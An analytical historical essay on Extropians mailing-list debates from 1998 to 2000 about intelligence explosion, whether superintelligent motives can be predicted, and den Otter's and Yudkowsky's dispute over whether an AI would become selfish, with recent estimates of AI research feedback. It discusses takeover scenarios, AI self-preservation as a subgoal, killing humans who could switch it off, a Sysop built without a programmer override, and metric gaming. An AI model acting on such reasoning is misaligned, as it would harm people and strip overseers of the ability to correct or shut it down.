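Hanson examined the example in a September 1998 post, during the debate he had organised on Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, then explained why he didn't believe it.

Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that hardware improves faster in proportion to the amount of thinking that goes into it. If this meant the thinking of all humanity, Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 and the doubling time of computers had not fallen to match. If it meant only the thinking of hardware researchers, he thought their numbers had grown over half a century without a proportional gain in speed, but he wasn't sure and asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

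Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the example as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He called the scenario implausible because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He also considered it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed. He argued that once technology can improve minds, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and that this feedback speeds up progress vastly. His own forecast was bolder than the example. He thought that with enough computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman AI running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

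The reply drops the example and relies on a general claim about feedback, which isn't enough, because compound interest is also positive feedback and produces only exponential growth. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, had raised this problem about an hour earlier. He noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. Having computers supply the ideas too was the obvious next step, but he could not see why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

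Hanson's evidence also has a weakness, because he counted researchers, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined the same researchers thinking faster. Ten people may duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, which one person working ten times as fast would avoid.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long debate in 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to distinguish using computers from running on them. He guessed that if engineers at the chip maker Intel had computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling might take seventeen months instead of eighteen, because their computers were not what limited them. But if the engineers were uploads, with robotic hands and sensors that sped up with them, and they moved onto chips six doublings faster, an outside observer would see progress speed up 64 times. He warned again that this was not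 a forecast. Hanson answered in the comments that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without producing acceleration, and that the model left out what even the simplest standard growth models include.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", which researchers can try to measure. These returns are how much thinking ability a mind gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself.

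### Measuring the feedback in AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much faster a technology improves when it is 1% better. If the rate of improvement rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates on its own. If it rises by exactly 1%, progress is exponential. If it rises by less, progress gradually slows unless people put in more and more effort. The percentage by which the rate rises is the same quantity as *a* in Kurzweil's appendix.

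Drawing on work by Bloom and colleagues, they report that the figure is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. So Hanson was right about chips, which kept improving at a steady pace because companies kept adding researchers. Kurzweil's equations allow for rising spending through N, but they set a at 1 before any extra spending, which is too high for the hardware he based them on.

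AI research could be different, because AI now does part of it. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI can find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for overall AI ability. They estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the score. The loop would sustain itself if each point made AI research about 15% more productive, because 6.5 points would then be enough to produce another improvement of the same size. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, so each round of improvement is smaller than the one before. They say the figure has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

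The 9% rests largely on what people report about their own work. Technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4. Favaro and Clark report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The trend in these figures is upward, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and an eightfold increase in code does not necessarily increase discoveries by the same factor.

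Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. Researchers have to test new algorithms on large numbers of chips, and smarter AI doesn't immediately supply more chips. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, and further work on the cheap process barely helps. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can perform from how much research it delivers for a given amount of computing. He finds that the slower-growing of the two sets the pace, so an explosion that relies on software alone needs both to grow fast enough.

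Fast progress does not show that the self-improvement loop has become self-sustaining, since more money and chips can also speed up progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like that of an epidemic, which exceeds 1 when improvements amplify one another. This number can pass 1 before anyone notices that progress is accelerating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more confident about what comes next. It notes that AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, expects AI to do most AI research within a few years, and argues that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion could follow. All of this could be true even if the loop is still too weak to sustain itself today.

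### Kurzweil's dates and the merger with machines

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and, as LessWrong records, the Singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Neither year has arrived, and the evidence on feedback doesn't rule out either forecast.

His record on nearer dates is mixed. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. This fairly describes how companies came to train language models, though his date was slightly early. He did worse on ageing. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. In 2024 he said that by 2029 diligent people would gain back a full year of life expectancy for every year they lived.

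Kurzweil's hardware forecasts would change little if he had misjudged the brain's computing capacity. In the 2005 appendix he puts that capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expects $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. Simulating every nerve cell in more detail would require about a thousand times more, which by his formula adds only about eight years. But he also says that hardware is not enough. He finds it most compelling to develop the software by copying the design of the human brain, after microscopic robots have scanned one from the inside.

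This plan largely explains why he hardly faces the problem of alien motives. If engineers copy the brain and people then join their minds to the copy, nobody has to guess what the superintelligence wants, because it is a continuation of us. He writes in the 2001 essay that civilisation "will remain human". *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying we will be funnier, sexier and better at music. Even the computers in his 1999 book have emotions and demand civil rights.

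Kurzweil thinks that people who prefer not to merge with machines would see the superhuman minds as "transcendent servants", able to satisfy human wishes with a trivial part of their power. He says these minds would revere their biological origins but does not explain why. Vinge also hoped that people could take part in the Singularity, but he feared that enhanced humans would keep their old ruthlessness.

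The merger may also come too late to help. The AI systems of 2026 learned mostly from text, not brain scans, and nobody has merged with one. Kurzweil puts the Singularity sixteen years after human-level AI, and he expects a machine that reaches the human level to surpass it. For some of that time, machines could be more capable than people and still separate from them, and they would not share our motives by default.

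## The 1998 discussion of whether superhuman minds can be predicted

If machines could surpass people and remain separate from them, somebody needs to work out what those machines would want, or show that nobody can. The Extropians argued about this twice in 1998. A remark by the subscriber Dan Clemmensen started the first exchange in July. Hanson organised the second, in September, around Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity is unknowable.

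### Clemmensen's argument

Clemmensen expected the first superintelligence (SI) to begin as one person working closely with a computer. In May, he reasoned in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans* (Clemmensen, 1998) that this pair could add computing power so fast that it would take over the world before a second SI existed. It might later drop its human half, but he thought this decision, like all its others, was "beyond analysis by humans". On 15 July he called the motives of an SI "intrinsically unpredictable" and saw no reason to expect it to be hostile, kind or indifferent. He hoped it would be kind and thought the possible benefit was worth the risk.

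That last judgement is hard to reconcile with the others, because calling a gamble worth taking requires some idea of the odds. Hanson objected instead to Clemmensen's claim that it was impossible to assign a probability to anything an SI might do, unless physics ruled it out. He said this was clearly false if taken literally. Clemmensen cheerfully agreed, since he could pick any number between 0 and 1, but said he could not defend his choice. He argued that an SI would be far more intelligent than we are, so we might not understand its motives, let alone predict them. Its actions would depend on those motives, because only the laws of physics would limit it.

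He then listed seven motives, each with an action that might follow. For example, an SI that wants to become more intelligent quickly turns the solar system into a computer. One that wants to die switches itself off, and one that decides SIs are a bad thing destroys humanity as well as itself. One that wants to see the end of the universe as soon as possible accelerates until less time passes for it than for everything else. One that finds humanity wonderful as it is goes into hiding and suppresses all research that might produce another SI. Clemmensen asked how anyone could assign probabilities to these motives, or to the step from each motive to its action. He also asked whether the human ideas of motive and action would apply to an SI.

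Clemmensen is right that power makes motives matter more. A castaway whose only food is coconuts will eat them whatever his tastes are. If he is rescued and inherits a fortune, we need to know his tastes to predict what he will eat. But this only shows that we would need to know a superintelligence's motives. Clemmensen thinks we can't know them because of its intelligence.

Hanson said that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of how to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could. Clemmensen answered that he could look that up, or ask an expert and check the reasoning. But he said there was no literature on the psychology of superintelligences, and he didn't much trust the experts on human psychology.

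Hanson also asked why Clemmensen tied motives so closely to intelligence. He thought that as a creature becomes more intelligent, its main purposes stay much the same, but its tactics change as it learns which actions lead to which results. Clemmensen replied by asking whether humans have the same motives as ants. He believed that human motives are far more complicated, and that an SI's would be proportionately more complicated than ours.

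The comparison with ants is weak evidence, because ants differ from us in many ways besides intelligence. Most are sterile workers who serve a queen, and their motives evolved to suit that role. A fairer test would compare minds of the same origin. Clever people seem to want company, comfort, safety and status much as other people do, which supports Hanson's view, although the range of human intelligence is tiny compared with the gap he was discussing.

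### Selection effects and legacy motivations

On 20 July Hanson proposed a way to predict what future creatures will want. He would first ask which motives selection would favour in their situation, then add "legacy motivations", the wants that descendants of present creatures keep from their ancestors, "translated to a new context".

A desire can lead to surprising behavior. People evolved a taste for sweetness when it led them to ripe fruit, and companies now sell them sweet drinks with no sugar. Someone who knew only about the taste could have predicted that people with better technology would still seek sweet things, but could hardly have predicted diet drinks.

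Hanson applied his method to two items on Clemmensen's list. He thought that neither selection nor legacy favoured wanting to die, except under certain translations. He gave no example, but one might be an uploaded woman who would have risked her life for her family. If she were one of a thousand copies of herself, she might switch herself off without much regret to free computing power for the others. He thought that selection and legacy both favoured wanting to spread through space, and he had written a paper on how colonists would compete.

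It is harder to judge how likely an SI is to hide to protect humanity. Legacy gives this motive some support, since people protect things they admire. Selection usually favors creatures that expand over those that stay small, but this SI suppresses its rivals, which leaves no competitors for selection to favor. So the method can suggest that some motives are likelier than others, but it doesn't produce the reliable probabilities Clemmensen had asked for.

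Hanson allowed that intelligence might affect motives in two ways. Intelligent creatures can foresee what behaviour selection will favour, so those that want to succeed can adopt it at once, without generations of selection. They may also try to organise their scattered inherited wants under a few simpler principles. Otherwise, he saw no reason to expect motives to change much.

Clemmensen replied the same evening that selection needs a population whose members copy themselves with variations. He said there might be such a population of superintelligences somewhere, but the only superintelligence that mattered to us was the one our own Singularity would produce.

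This is a good objection to the first half of the method, though selection might still act on the rival projects trying to build the first SI, or later, if the SI sent out copies that lost contact and began to differ. But Clemmensen's own scenario supports the second half, because an SI that begins as a person joined to a computer starts with that person's wants.

### Choosing one's own motives

Clemmensen also objected that a superintelligence controls its own motivations. It might choose to keep the ones it inherited, but he thought this was not certain "or even likely". He immediately added, with a smiley, that by his own rules he could not assign a probability to it.

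A mind that controls its own motives still needs some basis for choosing among them. Suppose a smoker takes a pill that removes her craving because she also wants to stay healthy. A friend who knew both wants, and knew which was stronger, could have predicted that she would take the pill. An SI deciding what to want next is in the same position, because it can judge the candidates only by what it already wants. It will usually have a reason to keep its most important aims. An SI that wants to protect forests, for example, will expect fewer forests to survive if it stops wanting to protect them.

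An SI could choose its motives at random, but it would first have to want to do that. A more serious possibility is that some aims are objectively right and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and adopt them. Yudkowsky took this seriously at the time and planned an AI with only provisional goals, which it would hold while it worked out whether anything was worth doing. In *Singularity Analysis*, an essay that grew out of the September debate, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a "moderate probability" to the AI becoming certain that all goals have zero value. Its provisional goals would then collapse and it would do nothing further. He did not worry about this case, because if nothing has value, no decision he made beforehand could matter.

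Even this AI starts with a motive to find out what is worth doing. Its later behaviour follows from that motive and the answer, so a human who worked out the answer first could predict that behaviour.

So new motives have to grow out of old ones, but this doesn't make them easy to forecast. Hanson's remark about simpler principles shows why. Suppose a woman values both honesty and kindness and wants to reduce them to one principle. She might conclude that honesty matters because lies hurt people, or that people owe one another the truth whether or not it hurts. Both principles might fit nearly everything she has done so far but would lead to different choices in new situations. An SI could revise itself many times, judging each revision by the results of the one before, until a small difference at the start had become a large one. Clemmensen did not make this argument, but it supports him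 better than an SI's control over its own motives does by itself. To answer it, a forecaster would have to know the SI's first motives in detail and how it settles conflicts between them.

### Finney's butterfly

Finney joined the thread the next day and began with a popular analogy, in which posthumans are as far above us as we are above insects. Since insects understand nothing about us, it seems to follow that we can understand nothing about posthumans.

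He first noted that insects probably don't understand anything. They may be more like small robots, so humans are only one of many things they fail to understand. To make the analogy fair, he looked for something insects do have, and settled on a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and knows when to rest. Even if this behaviour is unthinking, it contains information about the butterfly and its surroundings.

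Finney then argued that this model still works rather well when the butterfly meets a human. The butterfly avoids people as it avoids other large animals, and some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have models good enough for them to thrive among people. These insects' models don't cover what a person will say or build. Finney concluded that we might draw some simple and correct conclusions about how posthumans will behave while missing nearly everything they think. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection might be an example.

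The argument is effective against the claim that we can predict nothing, but less reassuring about our safety. The butterfly's model covers people with nets. It doesn't cover insecticide, or a farmer who ploughs up the meadow for reasons unrelated to butterflies. Insects can accurately predict the things they try to predict and still die from something they couldn't represent.

Speed is another difficulty. Butterflies had a very long time to evolve their wariness of large animals. Leitl argued two days later that evolving software might pass through a generation in a microsecond and rebuild physical things within minutes or hours, leaving humanity no chance to adapt. Unlike butterflies, people can reason about a danger they have never met, but on Leitl's timetable they would have to reason correctly the first time. Another subscriber, Gerhard Kessell-Haak, thought chimpanzees were a better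 comparison than insects because they have complex social lives and a simple sense of self.

Hanson praised Finney's analysis but found a different part of the analogy disturbing. Humans have little use for ants and usually kill them when they can. If we could offer ants a cup of syrup to clear the dust from a chalked area, he wrote, we would love them, and their future would be secure. Ants could do the work, but we can't ask them to. Software is stupider than ants but has better prospects, because programmers can tell it what to do and connect it to other software. Hanson thought human language was flexible enough for transhumans to give us instructions, so if they had no use for us, it would be because we could not do the work or something else did it more cheaply.

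That is a real danger. Horses followed instructions well enough to pull ploughs and carriages for centuries, but they lost most of that work when engines became cheaper.

Damien Sullivan defended prediction on more theoretical grounds. He distinguished failing to predict the future from being unable to imagine it. Nobody in 1798 could say how 1898 would turn out, and science-fiction writers are often wrong, but Sullivan thought Vinge was worried that writers would be unable to project anything at all. Sullivan also drew on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can act as such a computer, so if a computer can emulate him, he wrote, he can emulate the computer. Leitl disagreed, arguing that if he could understand an SI to any meaningful extent, either it would not be an SI or he would be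 its equal.

Sullivan's argument shows at most that no step in an SI's thinking is beyond us. A person could follow every step without understanding the whole, and following the steps takes time. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, as Kurzweil estimated, a person doing one calculation a second would need about 300 million years to work through a single second of human-level thought. Sullivan conceded that a detailed understanding of an SI might be obsolete by the time we reached it. Forecasters therefore need shortcuts, such as knowing what the SI wants.

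### The September debate

By late July Hanson had given several reasons for not treating the Singularity as a horizon. One was that people who understand banking or art today know things that will still be relevant to banking and art after the Singularity. He also thought that knowledge of the distant future grows gradually, so that people in 1998 knew more about 2098 than people in 1898 had. Clemmensen doubted that a single SI would need banks, and compared human ideas about its art to a chimpanzee's ideas about ours. He added that confidence in accumulated human insight had already produced Christianity, communism and Freudian psychology.

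Hanson then put the question to Vinge. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did. Vinge replied to each of them, and anyone on the Extropians list could join in from 6 to 20 September. Finney reposted his insect argument as part of this debate on 7 September.

In his replies, Vinge noted that most critics in earlier conversations had doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, whereas these commentators more often doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people. Some of Vinge's fans, he said, rebuked anyone who tried to think past it, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

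He had some grounds for the complaint. A year earlier, a subscriber had told the list that he felt implicitly forbidden to imagine life after the Singularity because others would dismiss his dreams as too small. He also said his interest was fading. Clemmensen replied that he limited such speculation because it had no bounds.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He defended a mild form of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to understand. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view plausible. He imagined a creature whose conscious part was no deeper than a human's but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because it drew on an enormous amount of unconscious work. We might understand what such a creature wanted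 without seeing how it reached its answers. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he still placed himself more strongly than most people on the side of the event horizon, and said that a goldfish could not understand their interview.

On 16 September Vinge reduced his concept to two points: that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that it would produce forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. He said this left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood, calling the ranking "really foolish" and dating it to the second. The most likely was a very fast takeoff spread across a network of many small processors. Next came no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Tied for third were the amplification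 of human intelligence and "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually form a single superorganism.

Vinge could rank these without contradicting himself because they are mostly about how superhuman minds might arrive, and none is about what those minds would want. Clemmensen made the same distinction in July, when he said he was very interested in forecasts up to the arrival of the SI and relatively uninterested in what came afterwards.

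Hanson gave up half an hour after forwarding Vinge's message to the list, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to examine, but by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast change would follow, but Hanson complained that Vinge did not treat them as part of the concept and would not elaborate on or defend them.

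Hanson's summary is slightly unfair because it leaves out Vinge's second point, about understanding. But Vinge gave no way to tell whether progress had become "qualitatively less understandable", and on some readings it already had. Sullivan observed in the same debate that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747. He argued that companies were already superhuman, and that in this sense the Singularity had happened. If he is right, companies are evidence for Hanson's side. Few people understand all of a large company's knowledge, yet investors and rivals can often guess what it will try to do, because companies that lose money tend to disappear and the people who run them have familiar human wants. The comparison may not hold for an SI, which, unlike a company, might not be made of humans.

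Yudkowsky thought Hanson had chosen the wrong subject. He wrote that his own question was about Earth's Singularity, because the participants could discuss facts about Earth but not about Vinge's mind. A week later he posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity reveals itself to each man according to his profession. The economist finds that it will proceed at a rapid but knowable pace, and the cognitive engineer (Yudkowsky himself) finds that intelligence will tear down the foundations of the world. On 20 September the Australian transhumanist Mitchell Porter announced that he had discovered what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. One result was that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans.

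On 8 September, Yudkowsky had already answered Finney's butterfly with a more useful suggestion, that human survival depends on three questions about the motives of SIs. Do they still care about efficiency, and so need our atoms? Do they consider humans valuable? If they do, would they upgrade us by force? If they need our atoms and do not value us, we die. If they value us and would not force us, we stay as we are until we choose to grow. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that they changed every month. A butterfly's model could handle questions like these, since none requires us to follow an SI's thoughts.

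Hanson's method could help answer these questions in some cases. If many superintelligences compete, selection gives us evidence about what they will want, and if they descend from uploads, so does their legacy. The method helps least with the kind of AI Yudkowsky intended to build, a single AI that programmers write from scratch, because it would have no rivals or ancestors.

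## Would a superintelligence put itself first? Den Otter and Yudkowsky, March 2000

Den Otter thought that even an AI without rivals or ancestors would reason its way to selfishness. He argued about this with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list in the summer of 1999, and again at greater length in March 2000.

A practical choice about what to build first lay behind the argument. In July 1999 den Otter wrote that creating a superintelligent AI and hoping it would be kind was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". The next day another subscriber, paul@i2.to (1999), quoted the remark in *IA vs. AI was* and agreed with it. Yudkowsky answered that he used almost exactly those words about attempts to stop or slow the Singularity.

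### Uploads first or AI first

Den Otter wanted a group of people to upload at the same moment, so that nobody got a head start. In his March 2000 version, researchers would first test the procedure on rodents, dogs and monkeys. Powerful computers with no minds of their own would then upload the participants, perhaps into separate capsules that left for space. He compared superhuman AI to a genie that might grant a thousand wishes or send you straight to hell. He would release it only in an emergency, such as self-copying nanomachines already consuming the planet.

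Yudkowsky thought this plan would come too late. In his post of 1 August 1999, he expected nanotechnology around 2015, AI around 2020 and uploading around 2040, and he considered a nanotechnological war nearly inevitable, given enough time. When he reopened the debate in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) called a self-improving AI with suitable instructions before 2015 "a realistic possibility", but not the uploading of a thousand people by then, and neither happened by that year.

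Yudkowsky claimed that building AI first was the right choice for egoists, altruists and people who wanted to serve whatever was objectively good, so he didn't ask den Otter to become less selfish.

### The Sysop

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI called the Sysop. A computer's operating system lets many programs run side by side and stops one from overwriting another's memory. The Sysop would do something similar for minds. People could upload and make themselves as intelligent as they liked, but they could act on the physical world only through the Sysop's interface, which would block requests that harmed others. Yudkowsky didn't believe that anyone could coerce a superintelligence, but he hoped that if no ultimate goal attracted all advanced minds, the Sysop would carry out its first instructions, which he called momentum, "for lack of anything better to do".

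Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. He compared the scheme to a government that put a chip in everyone's head to prevent violence, which the Extropians would certainly have rejected. Yudkowsky replied that such a government would be unacceptable because evolution had made humans corruptible. He said an AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after human women. He had considered an override for the programmers but decided against it, because he thought the social anxiety caused by planning one would outweigh the danger of not having one. But a Sysop with a mistake in its goals could do great harm without being corrupt, and nobody could then correct it.

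Den Otter proposed building three to ten Sysops that would act by majority vote, like the computers on the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky preferred to put the duplicate parts inside one mind, because he thought several individuals with the same architecture were "just asking for trouble". Voting can catch a fault in one machine but not an error that all of them share, and copies of one AI would share its goals.

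### From any goal to selfishness

Den Otter set out his whole argument in a post of 18 March. A superintelligence that wants to do anything has to stay alive to do it, and to stay alive it needs as much control over its surroundings as possible. By definition, it has less control over other minds, so it has to study them and rank them by the threat or benefit they offer. It can live in harmony only with minds that are sure to remain insignificant or that permanently think as it does. Den Otter concluded that it is likely to end up completely selfish.

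Den Otter's logic has gaps, which appear when one takes the steps separately. Xiaoguang Li, who was following the thread, however, thought the logic on both sides was nearly flawless and that the two men found different premises self-evident.

Yudkowsky had attacked the first step in August 1999 by writing it out as "For all goals G: Survival is a subgoal of G", which is false for some goals. A mind that wants to maximise human pleasure might rationally die in a raid on people trying to prevent that. A mind also doesn't always need to be the one that survives. If it wants to eradicate malaria and a better mind with the same aim is ready to take over, it loses nothing by shutting down. Survival is still a useful means to most goals, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro later built a more careful argument on this, but that doesn't make survival an end in itself. By 13 March 2000 den Otter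 agreed, calling survival a "super-subgoal" that was rather pointless for its own sake.

It is also only generally true that seeking control helps a mind survive. A traveller who drives a thousand miles because he can't bear to let a pilot fly him has more control but is more likely to die. Yudkowsky made much the same point about den Otter's own plans, arguing that if den Otter wanted control in order to survive, he should give it up wherever that improved his odds. In a reply to another critic, who signed as sayke, Yudkowsky remarked that people have no personal control over their own neurons, and that maintaining control just means using the tool most likely to work.

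Whether a superintelligence would then target other minds depends on its goal. A Sysop that killed people because they might threaten its goal of protecting people would defeat that goal. Yudkowsky said that even simple planning software could avoid that mistake. He also expected the Sysop to write software so secure that no mind inside could break out. But he granted that destroying humans because they threatened the goal of manufacturing shoes might be a "valid" chain of logic.

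That concession gives den Otter most of what his argument needed. Even if the shoemaking AI weren't selfish, it could be a danger to people once it noticed that they could switch it off or use the leather for something else. Unlike a selfish mind, it would let someone scrap it if that led to more shoes. Until that happened, people might be unable to tell the two apart, and would be in similar danger from both.

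Den Otter replied that a Sysop might not keep its protective goal. A glitch, or some process that nobody yet understood, could make it drop its original instructions, and killing people might then make sense. Yudkowsky answered that a Sysop would need a reason to do this, and that without one it might as well reprogram itself as a pepperoni pizza. This is a fair answer to the worry that the Sysop would change its goals deliberately, but not to the worry about a glitch, which could happen without a reason. Yudkowsky accepted responsibility for estimating that risk and thought that if nothing went wrong in the first few hours, people would be safe forever. Den Otter pointed out that a few hours might be thousands or millions of years for a mind that fast.

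Yudkowsky also still thought the Sysop might discover an objective morality, which would take precedence over its instructions. He wrote that if he and den Otter were superintelligent and an objective third mind decided that they needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide. Den Otter didn't find this comforting. Both men accepted that AI motivations were "a coinflip".

### Goals without a point of view

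Yudkowsky had a more general reason for expecting an AI not to favour itself. Most human goals are what he called observer-biased, meaning they favour whoever holds them. Two hungry men who each have the goal "I get the loaf" want different things, but they would want the same thing if each had the goal "the youngest child gets the loaf". He argued that people favour themselves because natural selection worked mainly on individuals, and that an AI, having no such history, was as likely to favour den Otter, or "some quark somewhere", as itself.

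Den Otter objected that all goals depend on an observer. Yudkowsky then corrected his terms, saying that even if every goal is observer-dependent, it need not be observer-biased. A goal may exist only in somebody's mind without being about that person. Den Otter called this "a lot better", but he still regarded a selfless being as a lower form of life, though he admitted this might be a matter of taste.

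He had also argued that a mind with no self would probably do nothing, while a mind with a self would eventually reason its way to selfishness. Route-planning software is a small counterexample to the first claim, since it compares roads and picks one with no stake in the journey. Yudkowsky wrote that to act, a mind needs a model of the world, goals, a set of available actions, and code that chooses the action whose predicted result best meets the goals. The mind would appear in its own model, but only as one more object.

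Still, the remark about the quark is too strong. An AI figures in its own plans far more often than any given quark does, so it will far more often have a practical reason to protect itself than to protect that quark. Evolution explains how humans came to favour themselves, but programmers could write the same bias into an AI. When Yudkowsky asked den Otter in 1999 how he would program selfishness into an AI, den Otter replied, "Make survival the Prime Directive."

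### Self-improvement and outside rivals

Den Otter argued that an AI would have to evolve to become superintelligent, and would acquire the tendencies that evolution produces along the way. Yudkowsky said this confused evolution with self-improvement. Evolution involves selection pressures and competition for mates, and an AI that improves itself goes through neither.

On 24 March den Otter replied that the AI might still face outside competition from aliens, or from other AIs and uploads that became superintelligent independently at about the same time. Yudkowsky answered, much as Clemmensen had in 1998, that evolution requires a population, whereas humans would be living inside one superintelligence that either survived or didn't. Another dispute that autumn was over whether superintelligences would reproduce and so form a population.

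Yudkowsky also denied that fighting outsiders would make the Sysop harsher towards the people inside. He said a Sysop has no habits, so it wouldn't start treating its inhabitants the way it treated its enemies. But governments also treat their own citizens worse in wartime because wars consume resources. A Sysop in a close fight might want the matter its inhabitants were running on, and it would then have to choose between defending them and leaving them room to live.

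### Pleasure and altruism

Den Otter believed a free mind would end up wanting pleasure. In August 1999 he argued that people pursue goals because success feels good, so pleasure is what they really want, and staying alive is the safest way to get more of it. In March 2000 he extended this argument to an AI whose designers had left pleasure out. He put suffering at −1, the absence of feeling at 0 and pleasure at 1, and asked why a mind would stay at 0 if it could move to 1 without working any less well. He thought an AI searching for the meaning of life might well install a pleasure module.

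Yudkowsky replied that a mind changes its design only if its present design approves. A pleasure-seeking mind would approve of pleasure, but the Sysop wouldn't be one yet. He also argued that a rising number labeled "pleasure" in such a machine's memory is no more pleasure than the system clock is, unless it affects the rest of the mind.

This invalidates den Otter's scale, which puts pleasure above zero only by assuming that the mind already values it. His conclusion could still hold, though, because pleasant experiences might be objectively good, a possibility Yudkowsky took seriously. If they are, Yudkowsky's AI might discover this and pursue them, even though nobody had designed it to. Yudkowsky also conceded that a badly designed mind might start to treat its measure of success as the goal, like a sales manager who raises the figures by editing the spreadsheet.

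They disagreed in a similar way about altruism. Den Otter called it a compromise that evolution had forced on weak creatures who depend on one another. He argued that a superintelligence that could safely eliminate all competition would have no use for it. Yudkowsky answered that people are "adaptation-executors", not "fitness-maximizers". They act on the drives that helped their ancestors' genes to spread, and rarely think about spreading genes. For example, a couple who adopt a child may love it as much as any parents do.

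Selfishness is also a product of evolution. In September 1999 Yudkowsky had complained that den Otter dismissed every emotion except selfishness as an arbitrary product of evolution. A superintelligence that discarded altruism because it evolved would have equal reason to discard the urge to eliminate competitors. The argument is sound, but it gives altruism no advantage over selfishness. Yudkowsky described altruism as "at the core, inertia", unless an objective morality turned out to support it.

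### The particle gamble

On 18 March Yudkowsky put numbers on the choice between AI and uploading. He measured the prize by how many particles of matter den Otter could use for computing. The prize under the Sysop is a billion times smaller, roughly because everyone alive would get a share of the Solar System, whereas a victorious upload would take it all. The table adds to his figures the expected number of particles, which is the chance of getting the prize multiplied by its size.

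| Plan | Chance of success | Particles if it succeeds | Expected particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | 10% to 70% | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁴⁶ to 7 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Uploading | 0.0000001% to 0.1% | 10⁵⁶ | 10⁴⁷ to 10⁵³ |

Uploading comes out ahead in every case, by a little when its worst case is compared with the Sysop's best and by a factor of ten million at the other extreme. Yudkowsky also gave figures that included the rest of the galaxy, but these multiply both prizes by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same. Anyone who only wanted as many particles as possible should have sided with den Otter.

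Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on a premise he had stated five days earlier, that a thousand times as much mass doesn't bring a thousand times as much fun. In the table's least favourable case for the Sysop, it has a 10% chance and uploading has 0.1%, a ratio of 100 to 1. So the Sysop is the better bet across both ranges only if owning the whole Solar System is less than 100 times as good as owning a billionth of it, counting death as zero. If value rose with the square root of resources, the whole would be about 32,000 times as good, and uploading could still win. If value rose only with the number of zeros in the amount of resources, the whole would be about 1.2 times as good, and the Sysop would win easily.

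Most people's preferences are probably closer to the second rule. Yudkowsky had asked den Otter whether he would rather have one six-billionth of the Solar System's mass for certain or a one-in-six-billion chance of all of it. Den Otter took the certain share, which would weigh about a third as much as the dwarf planet Ceres. He said that only a superintelligence could know how much fun extra mass would bring, but that he cared about "threat control", or survival, rather than mass. Yudkowsky agreed that the differences in greed were too small to matter. If so, only the chances of survival matter to the choice.

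### The odds of survival

Yudkowsky admitted that he had originally pulled a figure of 30% for the Sysop "out of thin air", but he defended a range of 10% to 70%. He thought a figure above 70% was unjustifiable because so much was unknowable and nobody had seen signs of superintelligences elsewhere. He argued that a figure below 10% would require near-certainty either that hostile goals would override the Sysop's instructions or that nobody could give it stable goals. Den Otter called the range somewhat optimistic but "reasonable enough".

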